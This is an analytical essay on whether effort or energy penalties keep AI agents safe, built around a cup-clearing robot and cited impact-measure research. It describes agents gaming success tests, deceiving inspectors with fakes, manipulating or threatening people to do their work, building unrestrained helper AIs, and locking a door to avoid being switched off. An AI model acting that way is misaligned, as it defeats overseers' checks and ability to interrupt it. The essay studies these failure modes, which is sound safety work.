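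The opening post of *Laziness in AI*, an online discussion, suggests penalizing an AI for hard work. An easy first hour would earn half of the reward for resting, an easy second hour another quarter, and so on. If the reward for the task keeps its full size, this schedule mostly delays the work, because less than 0.1 percent of the reward for resting remains after ten easy hours. A commenter proposes something closer to a physical effort penalty, in which the AI predicts how many joules each candidate goal would take and rejects those that need a lot of energy. For example, an AI that values smiles could speak kindly to people or wire up their facial muscles, and speaking kindly takes much less energy.

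Heitzig's *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024) documents a project on agents that aim for an acceptable result instead of a maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes such an agent, whose expected results must fall within a chosen set, called an aspiration. The agent uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the plans that qualify. Low effort could be one of these criteria.

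Other researchers would limit the agent's effect on the world rather than its effort. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests penalizing changes to the environment or giving the agent a limited budget of impact.

Minimizing effort would keep an agent safe only if five conditions hold:

1. The meter records the effort that the agent really uses.
2. It covers every channel through which the agent can act.
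3. Harmful plans cost more than harmless ones.
4. The success test captures what people want from the task.
5. The limit still holds outside the training conditions.

### Clearing a cup from a table

Suppose a robot has to clear a 0.3-kilogram cup from a table, and success means that the table is empty. Lifting the cup 0.2 meters takes

$$m g h = 0.3 \times 9.8 \times 0.2 \approx 0.59 \text{ J}$$

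Sliding it 0.4 meters off the edge, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, takes

$$\mu\, m g d = 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 9.8 \times 0.4 \approx 0.35 \text{ J}$$

On this tabletop, sliding the cup takes less work than lifting it, so the robot slides it and breaks it, because the comparison doesn't include the cup's value. Sliding takes less work whenever $\mu d$ is smaller than $h$, so the choice depends on the surface. On a rubber mat with a friction coefficient of 0.8, sliding would take 0.94 joules, and the same robot would lift the cup.

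A robot that searches for the least work would find plans that take even less work. The table includes only driving work on the cup and leaves out the weight of the arm.

| Plan | Work | Table empty | Cup whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift 20 cm, set down beside the table | 0.59 J | Yes | Yes |
| Slide 40 cm off the edge | 0.35 J | Yes | No |
| Lift 1 cm, carry past the edge, let go | 0.03 J | Yes | No |
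| Lift 1 cm, set down on a tray at table height | 0.03 J | Yes | Yes |

The effort cost can't distinguish between the last two plans. If success also requires the cup to stay intact, only the first and last plans qualify, and minimizing effort selects the low carry over the high one. Protecting the cup therefore depends on the success test, because the effort cost only removes unnecessary lifting.

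On a real arm, the difference between lifting and sliding would be hard to detect. Deniz and colleagues' humanoid arm averaged about 132 watts during its reaches, so it would use 0.24 joules in about two milliseconds. The movement's duration and the arm's posture would affect energy use far more. A sweep would probably still use less energy because it needs no grasp, but Deniz and colleagues tested only reaching.

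### What the meter records

Nai and colleagues' tests on the Go1 showed that an effort formula can be wrong. According to Arbital, an agent that tries to minimize its impact may exploit even a subtle flaw in how that impact is measured. The same applies to effort, because the harder an agent searches for low effort scores, the more likely it is to find errors in the formula.

Agents also use energy to compute. Bjelonic and colleagues found that the ANYmal D's computers and sensors used nearly as much energy as its walking. If the energy penalty leaves out computation, the agent can plan for any length of time without penalty. *Laziness in AI* therefore also suggests minimizing computation, since people may find simple plans easier to understand and react to.

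But if the measured energy use includes computers and sensors, the agent can also save energy by switching off a camera or checking less often for people in its path. This risk is an inference, because the robots' policies controlled only their movements and could not have saved energy this way.

### Effort passed to gravity, people and machines

Lehman describes an early attempt by Karl Sims to evolve creatures that moved forward. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and covered ground by falling or somersaulting, so gravity supplied the energy. Similarly, if the table is 0.75 meters high, gravity does 2.2 joules of work on the falling cup, about six times the energy the robot used to slide it.

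An agent that can communicate could save energy by getting people to do its work. A loudspeaker that draws 1 watt for three seconds uses 3 joules, whereas the humanoid arm used an average of 71.5 joules per reach. Asking someone to clear the cup would therefore use much less of the agent's energy than clearing it. That is harmless if the person is free to refuse, but the energy penalty would be the same for a lie or a threat of the same length.

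An agent could also have other machines do the work. Arbital points out that an advanced AI might find it easy to build a second AI that pursues the task without restraint, and argues that the second AI's optimization should count against the first. An effort meter would likewise have to include the energy used by any machine the agent builds or switches on.

If a designer extended the meter to cover the whole building, the agent could lower the reading by turning off the heating. The designer could prevent this by counting only the energy used above what the building would have used without the agent, but would have to estimate that baseline.

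Armstrong and Levinstein note that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. A limit of 100 joules per agent has the same weakness, because a million agents could use 100 million joules. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence or output of the others, which they call a patch for one particular problem.

The falling creatures appeared in simulation. The examples of agents that recruit people or build other machines are inferences, because the policies in the robot studies couldn't do either.

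### Low energy is not low impact

A harmful plan can take less energy than a harmless one, though it takes more in the smile example. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine an AI that builds a house for a homeless family and tears down nearby houses for materials. If the nearest supplier is 50 kilometers away, taking bricks from next door could easily use less energy than fetching new ones.

The energy needed to press a switch is unrelated to the harm that pressing it can cause. Pressing a button 2 millimeters with a force of 2 newtons takes 0.004 joules, whether the button turns on a lamp or opens a dam.

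| | Small effect on the world | Large effect on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Little energy | Lifting a cup | Pressing a button that opens a dam |
| Much energy | Walking on a treadmill all day | Demolishing a house |

Armstrong and Levinstein try to measure the effect itself. They compare the world in which someone turns on the AI, an event called $X$, with the world in which the AI never starts, $\neg X$. One version of their penalty is

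$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

where $V_w$ is a list of millions or billions of facts about a possible world $w$, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is high if turning on the AI makes some combination of these facts much more or less likely.

The list can't include the AI's own electricity use, because that would directly reveal whether the AI is on. The impact measure therefore leaves out the quantity that an effort cost records. The list can include the electricity use of a whole county if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

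Impact also depends on what the agent can predict. In another example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then changes the result of a very close election. They argue this should count as low impact because so many minor events could have done the same. If the AI could predict the effect and served apricots to bring it about, the impact would be high, but making the breakfast would take no more energy.

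*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for irreversible side effects in an environment inspired by Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a worker can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there. Pushing it one square into a corner takes the same work as pushing it one square into the open, so an effort cost penalizes both moves equally.

The robot studies provide little evidence about whether economical behavior is harmless. Lehman notes that simulated worlds for robots usually contain only what the task requires, so the robot often can't damage anything important. A lack of damage in such a world doesn't show that an effort penalty prevents side effects.

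### Passing the success test cheaply

Taylor et al. quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that optimization often pushes the variables missing from an objective to extreme values. Adding effort to the objective leaves all the other missing variables unconstrained and may even push some of them to greater extremes. Another of their examples suggests how: an AI asked to make screwdrivers might make extremely tiny ones because they are cheaper and easier to produce.

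The agent may also deceive whoever checks the result. Taylor et al. describe a system that must put a sandwich in a room, where a camera, a scale and a person with a button confirm that it is there. The system could show the camera a printed picture, put a rock on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. A more elaborate deception would be to connect the system to a virtual world in which the sandwich exists. They doubt a system would do this for a sandwich, because making one is probably easier, but think it more likely when the task is very difficult.

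If an agent with an effort cost can pass a test either by doing the real task or by faking it, it does the real task only when that takes less effort. The effort cost therefore discourages elaborate deception but encourages easy deception. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could hide things under tables or in the wrong cabinets. If the right cabinet is farther away, hiding them also saves energy.

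Robots have already learned to do weaker versions of their tasks when this saved effort, as Peri and colleagues' crawling robot dog did. The dog didn't need to understand its reward to do this. These experiments don't show whether a more capable agent would deliberately deceive an inspector to save energy.

### How certain the agent has to be

Suppose the robot keeps its grip on the cup in 99 percent of attempts, and someone switches the robot off for an unrelated reason in 2 percent. Its chance of success is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97 percent. With a floor of 95 percent, the robot has no reason to take further precautions. It could even skip about 2 percent of its attempts and still meet the floor. Bohez and colleagues' simulated humanoid similarly saved effort by walking only as well as its floor required.

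If the robot must succeed at least 99 percent of the time, a perfect grip is not enough, because interruptions alone limit success to 98 percent. Only plans that make the robot harder to interrupt can meet that requirement, such as locking the door before it starts. Turning a key takes less than a joule, so an effort penalty would hardly discourage locking the door.

A high floor can therefore bring back the precautions that the proposal was supposed to remove. Some of them may take little energy. To reduce the chance of failure from 5 percent to 0.01 percent, the agent has to halve it nine times, which would take only 9 joules if each halving took 1 joule. The energy needed could rise much faster once the easy precautions run out, because guarding against a power failure takes more effort than tightening a grip. If no plan can reach the floor, effort hardly affects the agent's choice.

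The designer can set the minimum success rate below what the agent can achieve with normal interruptions, or leave interrupted attempts out of the count. But if interrupted attempts don't count, an agent about to fail could protect its success rate by getting someone to interrupt it.

### Limits that depend on the agent

A learned limit on effort can fail outside the training conditions, as it did when Bohez and colleagues asked their simulated Minitaur to go slightly faster. An agent that predicts the energy use of each plan before acting could instead apply the cost while it works, but the limit would then depend on its own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this problem for their impact penalty, which the AI calculates from its own probability estimates. The penalty could change if the AI changed how it made those estimates or processed the information behind them. They mention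 the argument that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment in future versions of itself, but do not find it fully reassuring.

A reply in *Laziness in AI* objects that designers would still have to solve inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal they intended. An agent that behaved lazily in training might have learned a different goal that only happened to produce lazy behavior there.

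The robot evidence doesn't cover agents that rewrite their own estimates, because the robots' policies couldn't do this. A separate run-time limit doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, as long as the agent can't alter the limit or the measurements it uses.

### Where effort costs can still help

Effort penalties remove wasteful motion, as the A1's change from tapping to walking showed. It is reasonable to infer from the robots that these penalties might also discourage needless trips and repeated checks in a more capable agent, but this applies only to waste that the penalty measures.

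A penalty can also bound effort, provided that the task reward has a maximum. If success is worth at most $V$ points, each joule subtracts $\lambda$ points and doing nothing scores zero, then a plan that uses energy $E$ is worth choosing only if

$$V - \lambda E \ge 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad E \le \frac{V}{\lambda}$$

With a reward of 10 points and a penalty of 0.1 points per joule, the agent never gains by using more than 100 joules. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly limit the task reward so that a large gain on the task can't outweigh a large impact. Requiring a minimum level of success doesn't limit effort by itself, since the agent has to use as much energy as that level requires. A designer would also need to set a limit on energy and let the agent give up when it can't reach the required level within that limit.

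With a budget, the agent also no longer has to minimize energy use. A budget of 1 joule permits both lifting the cup by 20 centimeters and sliding it off the table. The agent could then use a measure of side effects to choose the lift, which it would have rejected if it were strictly minimizing effort. One such measure, in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, penalizes irreversible actions, and breaking a cup is hard to reverse.

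Combining these measures brings back the problem of choosing a weight. Armstrong and Levinstein's overall objective is

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the task reward, $R$ is the impact penalty and $\mu$ is its weight. A designer could start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it gradually. They warn that a single step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, and that in some cases no safe weight exists. The similar jump in Bohez and colleagues' Minitaur tests shows only that behavior can change abruptly, not that the new behavior will be dangerous.

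Ranking the objectives avoids having to balance them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a side-effect penalty above the assigned goal and proves that the best policy in its formal model never incurs more of this penalty than necessary. *Non-maximizing policies* starts with the goal and applies safety criteria to the plans that meet it. If every plan that completes the task is harmful, an agent that puts the goal first chooses the least harmful one, while an agent that puts side effects first may leave the task undone. Effort could come last in either design, used only to choose between plans that are otherwise equally good.

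The side-effect measure also has to allow the changes that people asked for. Taylor et al. want the homeless family to benefit from its new house, so the AI can't minimize every effect. Similarly, a robot penalized for any change to the room would leave the cup on the table.

A hard energy budget can rule out some physical harms even without a measure of side effects. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a hypothetical agent that fills a cauldron using a self-replicating robot, which then floods inhabited areas. Lifting 50 liters of water by one meter takes about 490 joules, while lifting a million liters that far takes about 9.8 million. A budget of 5,000 joules would be more than enough for the task but too little to pump the flood, as long as it covers all copies of the robot. It would not stop an agent from causing a flood by opening a valve below a reservoir,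 which takes little energy.
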